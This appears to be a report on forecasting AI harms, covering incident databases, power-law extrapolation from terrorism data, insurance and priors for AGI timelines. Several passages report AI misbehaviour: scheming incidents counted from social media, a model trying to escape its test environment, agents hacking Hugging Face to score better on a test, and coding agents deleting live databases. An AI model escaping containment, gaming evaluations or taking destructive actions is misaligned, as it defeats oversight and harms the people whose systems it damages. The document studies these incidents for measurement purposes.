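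The evidence on harm is much better for driverless cars. Companies reported 537 relevant crashes to the US road safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The researchers estimate that autonomous mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

The 2025 mileage is uncertain because the researchers inferred it from Waymo's announcements and two estimates of Waymo's share of all driverless miles, 49% and 68%. The 49% share implies about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the 68% share implies about 7.5. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

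This method is less suited to criminal attacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and many failed attempts go unreported. The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams. A forecaster looking for a trend in these harms will often have only the raw count, and no good way to tell whether a rise reflects more attacks, more successful attacks or more reporting.

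### How counts depend on who is looking

The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, searches social media for incidents of AI systems escaping human control. Its count nearly doubled between June and July 2026. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The researchers looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

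The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A more capable model scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the researchers counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

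An incident here is an event that a user noticed, captured and posted on X, and that a language model rated convincing. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so increased discussion of the subject is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But people were also giving AI agents more work, and the method does not measure how much more. The researchers accept that the rise could reflect changes in behaviour, more use of agents, or users getting better at posting good evidence.

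The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents the July figure as a record. Yet *Scheming in the wild* had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, about the same daily rate as in July. Either July was not clearly a record or the observatory had changed its method since March.

June also seems to have been unusually quiet. IT之家 reports a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026. If that total covers January through July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, compared with 158 in June and 306 in July. Much of July's rise would then be a return to the earlier level.

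Other collections count the same events differently. The OECD's monitor has a single entry for all of the observatory's July incidents, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July, about half as many as the observatory found in July alone. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, another collection, leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

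AI companies can see far more than any outside observer. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

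A large total is unsurprising given the amount of testing. Mills says companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In tests where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't complete the task any other way, it tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, and doubling the number of runs would double the count even if the model stayed the same.

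OpenAI's published cases are a much smaller set, with 19 by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A single case can be very large. In the one OpenAI's chief executive called the most severe, hundreds of agents coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test.

| Source | What counts as one | Are tests included? | Count |
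|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | A distinct event with convincing evidence on X | No | 306 in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm that editors accept | Sometimes | 148 added from May to July 2026 |
| Companies' internal reviews, as reported by Mills | A problematic step by a model, even if it failed | Yes | Tens of thousands over recent months |
| OpenAI's published cases | An episode that the company describes publicly | Sometimes | 19 by 16 October 2026 |

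None of these counts contradicts the others, because each has its own unit and covers different behaviour.

Counts also rise when people start looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recount that after the Hugging Face attack, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms, none of which had been discovered or disclosed before. A graph of incidents by date of discovery would show a sudden surge, even though the incidents had happened earlier.

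### When does a biased count still show the trend?

A database can miss nearly everything and still measure growth correctly, provided that it misses the same share each year. The relationship is

growth in the count = growth in harm × (later share recorded / earlier share recorded),

where each growth figure is a ratio, such as 1.55 for a rise of 55%. If a database records 2% of harms in both years, the last term is 1 and the count grows exactly as fast as the harm. If the share goes from 2% to 3.1%, the count rises by 55% with no growth in harm at all. The bias can therefore be large but must be stable, which is why Mengesha and colleagues put more trust in trends than in levels and insist on a fixed procedure for measuring both periods.

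Their cyberattack case shows how a change in the data source can affect a count. Verizon, a telecoms company, publishes yearly data breach figures gathered from police, insurers and other contributors. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall would look like a dramatic improvement to anyone who had only the large-firm figures, but the researchers think it is mostly noise and a change in who contributed data.

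A forecaster can sometimes use the overlap between two databases to estimate the share of harms that get recorded. Suppose one database lists 100 harms, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both, so the second contains 40% of the harms in the first. If the two databases are compiled independently, the second probably contains 40% of all harms, and the true total is about 80 / 0.4 = 200. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

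AI incident databases rely on many of the same news stories, so a case found in one is more likely than average to be in another. The overlap between two databases is therefore larger than it would be if they were independent, and a total estimated from that overlap is too low. Repeating the estimate each year could still show a change in the share of incidents recorded, as long as the databases' dependence on each other stayed about the same.

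The share of harmful incidents that the AI Incident Database records probably changes from year to year. Editors search some countries more closely in one year than in another, and journalists lose interest in types of harm that have become common. A 55% rise in the count is therefore poor evidence that harm rose by about half. It is fairly good evidence that harm didn't fall sharply, because the recorded share would have had to grow a great deal to offset such a fall.

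### What would mandatory reporting change?

A legal duty to report raises the share of incidents that get recorded and, more importantly, makes that share steadier, because reports no longer depend on what journalists find interesting. California requires driverless car companies to report their mileage as well as their collisions, which makes it possible to calculate a collision rate. Mandatory data still need cleaning. The US road safety regulator warns, for example, that several companies may report the same crash.

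Existing AI laws would add little to public incident counts. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require public disclosure.

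*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes extending the European reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. It also proposes legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. For forecasting, a duty to report exposure would be at least as valuable. AI companies already know how many conversations their chatbots hold and how many tasks their agents carry out, so they could publish incident rates that outsiders can only guess.

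A new legal duty to report incidents would disrupt the trend when it took effect. If it raised the share of incidents recorded from 2% to 80%, the count would rise 40-fold even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Forecasters would need the old, press-based count to continue alongside the new one for a few years to tell how much of the jump came from the law.

Some harms would still go uncounted because no company can report them. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used AI models that anyone can download to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Developers can't see how such models are used on other people's machines, which is one reason Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that is independent of the large developers. For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from platforms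 instead of incident reports. For example, a survey that asks a random sample of people whether they have lost money to a deepfake scam can find victims who never told a journalist or the police.

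## Can frequent small incidents reveal the chance of a large one?

Frequent small incidents can help a forecaster estimate the chance of a large one, provided the same process produces both. Statisticians have tried this on terrorism, where estimates of the chance of a large attack range from almost zero to about 35%, even when based on the same records. There is far less data on the size of AI incidents, and the largest AI harms may have different causes from the common ones.

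### The link between small and large events

Suppose that events arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and that each has the same exceedance probability q of reaching size x, independently of the others. Large events then have a hazard rate of λq a year and a cumulative hazard of λqT over T years, so the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−λqT).

The hard part is finding q. If many large events have happened, a forecaster can count them, as seismologists do with earthquakes of magnitude 8. If only one has happened, or none, the forecaster has to fit a curve to the smaller events and extend it.

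The most common curve for this purpose is the power law. Above some starting size m, it gives the chance that an event reaches size x as

(x/m)^(−a).

With a = 1.4, each doubling of size cuts the chance to 38% of what it was, whether from 10 to 20 deaths or from 1,000 to 2,000. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail.

### How likely was an attack as deadly as 9/11?

Clauset and Woodard applied this method to the 13,274 deadly attacks in their database. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the reported toll of the 11 September attacks in New York. They removed 9/11 from the data to estimate the chance of such an event from the other attacks alone. The deadliest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, so they had to extend the curve to more than five times that toll.

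Their simplest calculation takes two steps. Of the 13,274 attacks, 994 killed at least 10 people, or 7.5%. For those attacks, a power law with an exponent of 1.4 fits well. (The paper gives the exponent as 2.4, because it describes the probability of each exact size instead of the chance of reaching a size.) The chance that any one deadly attack reaches the threshold is then

q = 0.075 × (2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000029.

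Multiplying by 13,274 gives 0.38 expected attacks of this size and a 32% chance of at least one.

The estimate depends on the attack size at which the power law starts. If it starts at one death with the same exponent, the estimate is only 18%, because the curve then implies that 4.0% of attacks kill at least 10 people, when 7.5% actually did. Clauset and Woodard fitted only the larger attacks, which kept the smallest ones from distorting the curve.

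A slightly different set of attacks would have produced a different estimate of the exponent. To allow for this, Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap. A computer draws 13,274 attacks at random from the real list, returning each one after drawing it, so some attacks appear several times and others not at all. It then fits a new curve to the new list and calculates a new probability. After 10,000 repetitions, the average q was 0.000027, which means about 0.36 expected attacks and a 30% chance of at least one. The middle 90% of the results ran from 20% to about 40%.

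Letting the computer choose a new starting size for each list raised the average to 35% and widened the range to 18–67%. In 15% of the lists, it started the curve at four or five deaths, which produced much heavier tails.

### Why does another curve give 11%?

Clauset and Woodard also fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and a stretched exponential, another curve that can have a heavy tail. Both eventually fall faster than any power law as size increases.

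| Curve | Chance that a deadly attack reaches 9/11's size | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1 in 37,000 | 30% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% |

Under a log-normal curve, each doubling of size cuts the chance by a larger factor than the one before. Between 10 and 500 deaths, where nearly all the data lie, this effect is so slight that a statistical test could not distinguish the log-normal from the power law. At 2,749 deaths, the probabilities under the two curves differ by a factor of three, and the gap grows at larger sizes.

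The bootstrap shows how much the answer would vary with different data if the chosen curve were right, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty about which curve is right. The log-normal's 90% range is 6–17%, which doesn't overlap with the power law's 20–40%.

### The statisticians' objections

The journal printed six comments alongside the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. The most damaging one for the headline estimate comes from Reich and Porter (2013). They used a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve whose tail can be heavy, light or even end at a maximum size. The answer depended on where the curve started:

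| Curve fitted to attacks with more than | Number of attacks | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | About 0% |

Reich and Porter favour the higher starting points, because attacks with a dozen deaths may have little in common with 9/11. They draw a comparison with rainfall in the southern United States. Thunderstorms cause most of the rain there, but tropical storms cause most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms would be a poor guide to tropical storms.

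Mohler (2013) found something similar for attacks with explosives, where a single power law had given a 37% chance. That curve fitted the middle of the data well but the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks poorly. When he let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4%. He also asks whether every kind of attack can grow without limit. The power law for all attacks implies a 1% chance that the deadliest one kills about 37,000 people, which is hard to imagine with knives or guns. The database puts 9/11 in its "other" category of weapons, for which Clauset and Woodard estimate only about 6%.

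Schoenberg (2013) points out that a tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law and then drops off more steeply, sometimes fits earthquakes and wildfires better than a pure power law does. If terrorist attacks were modeled this way, 9/11 might be an outlier.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data, for which they could work out the right answer. In four of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the right answer about 90% of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

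In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answer that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They add that flexible curves can overfit, or follow chance patterns in the data, and that this risk grows as a higher starting point leaves fewer attacks to fit. They also think the smooth distribution of attack sizes worldwide is a reason to expect small attacks to be informative about large ones.

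Overfitting is a serious problem with only 33 attacks. Everyone here also left 9/11 out of the data. This is sensible for testing whether the attack was an outlier, but removing the largest event makes any tail look lighter. If 9/11 had a 30% chance under one curve and a 1% chance under another, its occurrence favours the first curve by 30 to 1. That ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, since nobody would have chosen this threshold without the attack.

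Simple curves also give unstable estimates when samples are small. For attacks in rich countries, about 5% of the data, Clauset and Woodard's own estimate was 3% when they set the starting size by computer and 23% when they fixed it at 10 deaths. The power law also seems to predict slightly too many very large attacks. It implies about four with 500 or more deaths, while the record has two, 9/11 and Sinjar. Chance alone would produce a shortfall like that about one time in five, so the data don't settle the dispute.

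### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

For their forecast of the next decade, Clauset and Woodard put 9/11 back into the data and considered three possible frequencies of deadly attacks:

| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000, the level of 2007 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

As Mohler notes, the frequency of attacks matters more here than the choice of curve. The yearly number of deadly attacks was supposed to make the problem easier, but it was itself hard to forecast because it had risen 20-fold between 1999 and 2006. White (2013) shows how badly past frequencies can mislead. Assassins killed three of the ten US presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. Using that rate, a forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.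 In 1864 the same method would have predicted none for the next 40 years.

Terrorism then became far more common. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from the University of Maryland group that runs the Global Terrorism Database, reports that attacks peaked at nearly 17,000 in 2014 and fell to about 8,500 in 2019. The yearly figures in Sizzltek Wiki's *Number of terrorist incidents by country*, which come from the same database, add up to about 95,000 attacks from 2012 to 2019, including those that killed nobody. From 1970 to 2007, 39% of the attacks in the database were deadly. The same share would mean about 37,000 deadly attacks from 2012 to 2019, or 4,600 a year. The true frequency was therefore probably well above the middle scenario and well below the highest one, although this database defines terrorism more broadly than the database used for the forecast.

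No attack reached the threshold. Statista's ranking of attacks from 1970 to January 2024 still lists 9/11 as the deadliest. With 37,000 deadly attacks, the chance of another one that size would have been about 68% under the power law and about 33% under the log-normal. The lack of such an attack therefore favours the log-normal by a factor of about two. Even that factor may be too high, because a power law fitted to the Global Terrorism Database itself implies a chance nearer 50%.

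Medium-sized attacks offer a quicker test, but curves that agree closely on attacks with 100 deaths can still disagree widely about attacks with 3,000. Zenko, of the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 82 attacks in 2014 that killed more than 50 people, of which 28 killed more than 100. A power law with an exponent of 1.4, fitted to data that ended in 2007, predicts about 31, which is close to the actual count. Reich and Porter's curve for attacks with more than 50 deaths predicts about 30, yet it gives 9/11 only a 1% chance.

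### Could the method work for AI?

An AI version of the calculation would need the size of each incident, usually in dollars or deaths. Public incident databases rarely record a dollar loss. If they also miss small losses more often than large ones, the recorded sizes will have a heavier tail than the real ones.

Even good data would leave a wide range. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 400 incidents a year, that 10% of them cost at least $1 million, and that a power law describes the larger losses. The running example's threshold of $100 billion is 100,000 times higher. For the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, the chance of at least one loss that large is

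| Exponent a | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% |

If the exponent a is estimated from n incidents, its standard error is about a/√n. Five years of complete records would give 200 incidents above $1 million. If the estimate were 1.0, its 95% range would be about 0.86 to 1.14, and the chance of a $100 billion loss would be between 0.2% and 5%. That range assumes that the power law holds for losses that large and that nothing changes before 2050.

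Insurance claims are the obvious source of better data on losses, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no complete claim histories for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, they instead simulated 25,000 episodes, each with a customer, a task and a log of the agent's actions, and used fixed rules to convert the actions into expected losses. Experts checked 300 of the resulting assessments and accepted 295 unchanged. Their agreement shows the rules are reasonable, but only real claims could show how often very large losses occur.

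Insurers do already carry a lot of AI risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues explain that most of it sits in cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so nobody prices it separately. They propose that insurers pool their incident data and also set prices partly by testing how well each agent performs. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market.)

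Their report also suggests that old claims may be of little use because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in three, so claims from three years ago would involve agents that did much shorter tasks. The worst incidents have already become more serious, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

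### When one failure reaches everyone

Using small events to estimate the chance of a large one assumes that the events are independent. But three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day.

Xu and colleagues show why an insurer can't remove this risk by adding customers. Let s be the yearly probability of a shared failure, F the average loss per customer in a year with such a failure, and O the average loss in an ordinary year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

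s (1 − s) (F − O)².

If s is 1%, F is $100,000 and O is $1,000, the expected loss per customer is $1,990 a year. Adding customers never brings the standard deviation below about $9,850, whereas it would shrink towards zero if the losses were independent.

A shared failure can also cause enormous losses without any single large claim. If 10,000 firms lose $10 million each, the total is $100 billion. A forecaster who studied only the sizes of individual claims would see nothing unusual beforehand. The resolution criteria would determine whether the total counts as one event.

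### Do the largest AI harms have different causes?

Some of the most feared AI disasters have little in common with the incidents recorded in databases. A deepfake scam can ruin thousands of people, but it is hard to see how one could kill 10,000, just as Mohler doubts that a knife attack could. To help a terrorist build a biological weapon, a model would need abilities that a scam doesn't require. If such abilities appear only in future models, past scams and chatbot errors, however many there are, can't show how likely those abilities are to cause a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues treat weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control as separate risks, which they think will need special institutions and government support.

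There is also a good case that small and large losses share a cause. The size of a loss often depends more on where a fault occurs than on what the fault is. Xu and colleagues point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it moves a software company's data and catastrophic in a financial workflow. In recent cases, AI coding agents have deleted live databases with a single command. The same mistake on a bigger system causes a bigger loss, so the frequency of small deletions is relevant to the chance of a large one.

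Data on terrorism offer some support for this view, because a single curve describes attacks of very different sizes and kinds reasonably well. The support is limited because several different distributions can combine into one smooth curve. Gill (2013) doubts that attacks from 1968 to 2007 share one distribution, given how much the groups, countries and methods changed. He adds that deaths are a poor measure of an attack's effect. For example, the murder of one soldier in London in May 2013 received far more attention in Western countries than attacks in Iraq that killed 449 people a week earlier.

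For AI, the answer probably differs between types of harm. Small incidents should be most informative about accidents in which agents damage data, money or equipment, and least informative about weapons. A forecaster can write the total rate of large events as

λq + r,

where r is the rate of large events whose causes don't appear among the small ones. Suppose that λq is 0.2% a year and r is 2%. A perfect study of small incidents would then find less than a tenth of the risk. Such a study gives a minimum for the total, provided that it doesn't overestimate the tail.

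Forecasters can partly test whether one curve describes both small and large harms. They could fit a curve to losses below $10 million, use it to predict how many losses will exceed $100 million, and compare the prediction with later records. Far more large losses than predicted would suggest that the large ones have a separate cause. A good match would support the curve only up to the sizes already seen, as the terrorism data show.

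### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

Even a correct probability of crossing a threshold doesn't show how bad the event would be. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that researchers often confuse probability with severity. In his example, a trader thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though less likely, could be much larger. Similarly, a health insurance policy that paid a fixed sum to anyone who was "very ill" would be poor protection, because the cost of illness varies so much.

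For a thin-tailed quantity, such as one that follows a bell curve, events beyond a very high threshold are mostly just beyond it. The threshold itself is then a fair guide to their average size. Under a power law, the average size of events beyond a threshold K is

K × a/(a − 1), for a greater than 1.

With the terrorism exponent of 1.4, attacks that kill at least 2,749 people kill about 9,600 on average. When the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of events.

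Two forecasters could therefore agree that there is a 5% yearly chance of an AI-driven loss of at least $100 billion and still expect very different damage:

| | Lighter tail (a = 3) | Heavier tail (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss of at least $100 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Average size of such a loss | $150 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Expected yearly cost of such losses | $7.5 billion | $55 billion |
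| Yearly chance of a loss of at least $1 trillion | 0.005% | 0.4% |

The second forecaster could lower the probability to 2% and still expect about three times as much damage as the first. Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't make someone good at managing real exposures. He also thinks psychologists have been too quick to accuse people of overestimating rare dangers, because people asked about the probability of a flood may also be thinking about how bad it could be.

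The average under a heavy tail depends on losses that nobody has seen, but losses must have some limit. If no loss can exceed $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the average in the heavier-tailed case falls from $1,100 billion to about $550 billion, so half of the original figure came from impossible losses. The lower figure is still nearly four times the other average, so Taleb's point still holds.

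The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has replied with colleagues that improving probability estimates and raising awareness of extreme risks are compatible aims. One way to combine them is to ask about several loss thresholds. The expected loss equals the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of loss, and each extra threshold fills in part of that curve. In the example above, a second question about losses of $1 trillion would separate the two forecasters. Taleb objects that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. A few thresholds can still give a minimum for the expected loss, but they don't show how much of it comes from losses above the highest threshold.

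The two Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 show how much a second threshold can add. They gave an 80% chance of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.61 and 0.51, so about a third of the events that pass the lower threshold would also pass the higher one. If events usually pass the thresholds because of deaths, the sizes differ by a factor of 10 and the implied exponent is about 0.5. If they usually pass because of dollar damage, the factor is 200 and the exponent is about 0.2. Both exponents are far below 1, so the expected damage would depend almost entirely on the largest possible loss. The forecasters may not have intended such an extreme implication, which can't be seen from either forecast alone.

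How much this matters depends on the decision. An investor in a catastrophe bond that loses its full value once damage passes $100 billion needs only the probability of passing that threshold. A government that promises to cover all losses above $100 billion also needs to know how large those losses could be.

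## How can an event that has never happened be given a yearly rate?

Large AI harms whose causes don't appear among small incidents still have some yearly rate, but forecasters can't calculate it from incident records. The only direct data are the years that have passed without such an event, which put an upper limit on the rate but give little indication of how far below that limit it is. To get a single figure, forecasters have to add assumptions or ask experts for their judgement.

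### What zero events can show

If an event has a constant yearly probability p, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not happened in n years, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its yearly rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the chance of n years without the event would be less than 5%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) sets out the derivation.

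The rule gives only a limit. For a best guess, we can use the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the 18th century. He treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing any data, which has the same effect as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After n years without the event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next year and k/(n + k + 1) that it happens at least once in the next k years.

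Both rules depend heavily on when the count of years begins. Three starting points are easy to defend for the running example, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The figures below assume that no such event has happened yet, although the strike on Minab might count as one.

| Counting from | Years without the event | Upper limit, events a year | Laplace, next year | Laplace, 2027 to 2050 |
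|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release (2022) | 4 | 0.75 | 17% | 83% |
| Start of the deep learning boom (2012) | 14 | 0.21 | 6% | 62% |
| Founding of AI as a field (1956) | 70 | 0.04 | 1.4% | 25% |

The middle row matches the median expert's forecast of 62% by coincidence, because a slightly different starting year would have given a different figure.

Counting years also gives 1960 the same weight as 2026, though hardly anyone used AI in 1960. If the use of AI had doubled every year, total exposure so far would equal only about two years at the current level. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1.5 events a year at today's level of use, which is too high to be useful.

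The limit is weaker still for a forecaster with a list of possible disasters, because at least one of them could easily have a high rate and not have happened yet. The standard correction replaces 3/n with ln(m/0.05)/n, where m is the number of disasters on the list. With ten disasters and 14 quiet years, the limit for each rises from 0.21 to 0.38 a year. Painsky derives a new limit that doesn't grow with the length of the list, for cases where every observation falls into exactly one category. His example is 58 new cancer cases among young Maori women in New Zealand, which included only 37 of 75 types of cancer, though the other 38 were clearly possible.

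The rule of three can be applied to AI incidents as well as cancer cases. The AI Incident Database had about 1,700 entries by September 2026, so a type of incident that had never appeared could still make up as much as 0.18% of the total. At 400 incidents a year, that is 0.7 events a year. Counting incidents instead of years barely lowers this limit, because the database has collected hundreds of incidents a year and 1,700 of them cover only a few years.

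### Converting between hazard rates and dates

The distribution of dates follows from the yearly hazard rates, because the event comes in year t only if it has not come earlier and then happens in that year:

P(event in year t) = e^(−H) × (1 − e^(−h)),

where H is the cumulative hazard up to the start of the year and h is the hazard during it. To go from dates to hazard rates, the forecaster turns each probability P into a cumulative hazard,

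H = −ln(1 − P),

and divides the increase in H between two dates by the number of years between them. For example, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.22 and 0.69. The average hazard rate between those dates is therefore 4.7% a year.

A forecaster's hazard rate can fall over time even if the true rate is constant. A forecaster who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year starts with a hazard rate of 5.5%. After ten years without the event, the lower rate has become more plausible, and the forecaster's hazard rate has fallen to 3.6%. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance also falls, from 1/72 after 70 years without the event to 1/82 after 80.

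### Davidson's model for artificial general intelligence

Laplace's rule works badly for events that nobody would have expected right away. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, showed this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Given 64 years of failure since 1956, the rule put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 20%. But it would also have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years.

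The length of a trial also affects the result. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the rule gives 83% for the first decade. If each lasts a month, it gives 99%.

Davidson replaced the rule with a more flexible one that has four inputs. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to p as failures accumulate. The other two inputs are the date from which to count failures and the definition of a trial. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

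1 / (1/p + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2 and v is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect of v with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/200 if v is 1 and 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference to his results.

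The first-trial probability matters much more. With v = 1 and 70 failed years, from 1957 to 2026, the model gives these chances:

| First-trial probability | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The 70 failures cut Laplace's estimate from 50% to 1.4%, but they cut a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370. A forecaster who ends up with a very low probability must therefore have started with one. Davidson likewise concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon.

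He chose p by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals and transformative technologies. To turn such a comparison into a value of p, he used the fact that with v = 1, the chance of success within the first k trials is

k / (1/p + k − 1).

In his made-up example, researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which gives p = 1/61. His actual comparisons, all of which he regarded as fairly weak evidence, led him to a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

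Davidson also tried trials that track the effort going into AI. One version treats each 4% increase in the number of AI researchers as worth one ordinary year. Another does the same for each 20% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Because both were growing quickly, these versions fit more trials into each calendar year:

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
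|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson estimates an overall probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He combined the three versions using weights he set by intuition, and included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible.

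### What is a first trial?

One objection to this model is that "the first trial" has no clear meaning. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so 1/300 can't be a literal estimate of the chance that someone would build it that year.

Davidson accepts that research is not a series of independent attempts. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, the yearly chance starts far lower but comes within a factor of two of his within a few decades. The estimates become similar because the number of remaining steps is also treated as unknown in the second model. He also lowers p when he shortens the trial from a year to a month, so that the choice of trial length doesn't affect the forecast.

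This resolves the difference between months and years, but it doesn't help anyone choose between years and computing power, and that choice changes the central estimate for 2036 almost fourfold. If computing power doubled every six months, each year would contain between seven and eight of Davidson's trials. It is better to treat p as a setting that produces a plausible spread of dates. The model then makes it easy to see what a forecaster has assumed, but the quality of the dates still depends on the judgement behind those assumptions.

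The latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, are much higher than Davidson's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Davidson's central first-trial probability, with calendar years as trials, gives AGI a 0.27% chance in 2027. The gap is more than a hundredfold, which is too large to be explained by the difference between the two milestones.

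The forecasts differ because they use different evidence. Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving. He warned that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of 2021 was still far from AGI. By late 2026, the same omission makes them much too low. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

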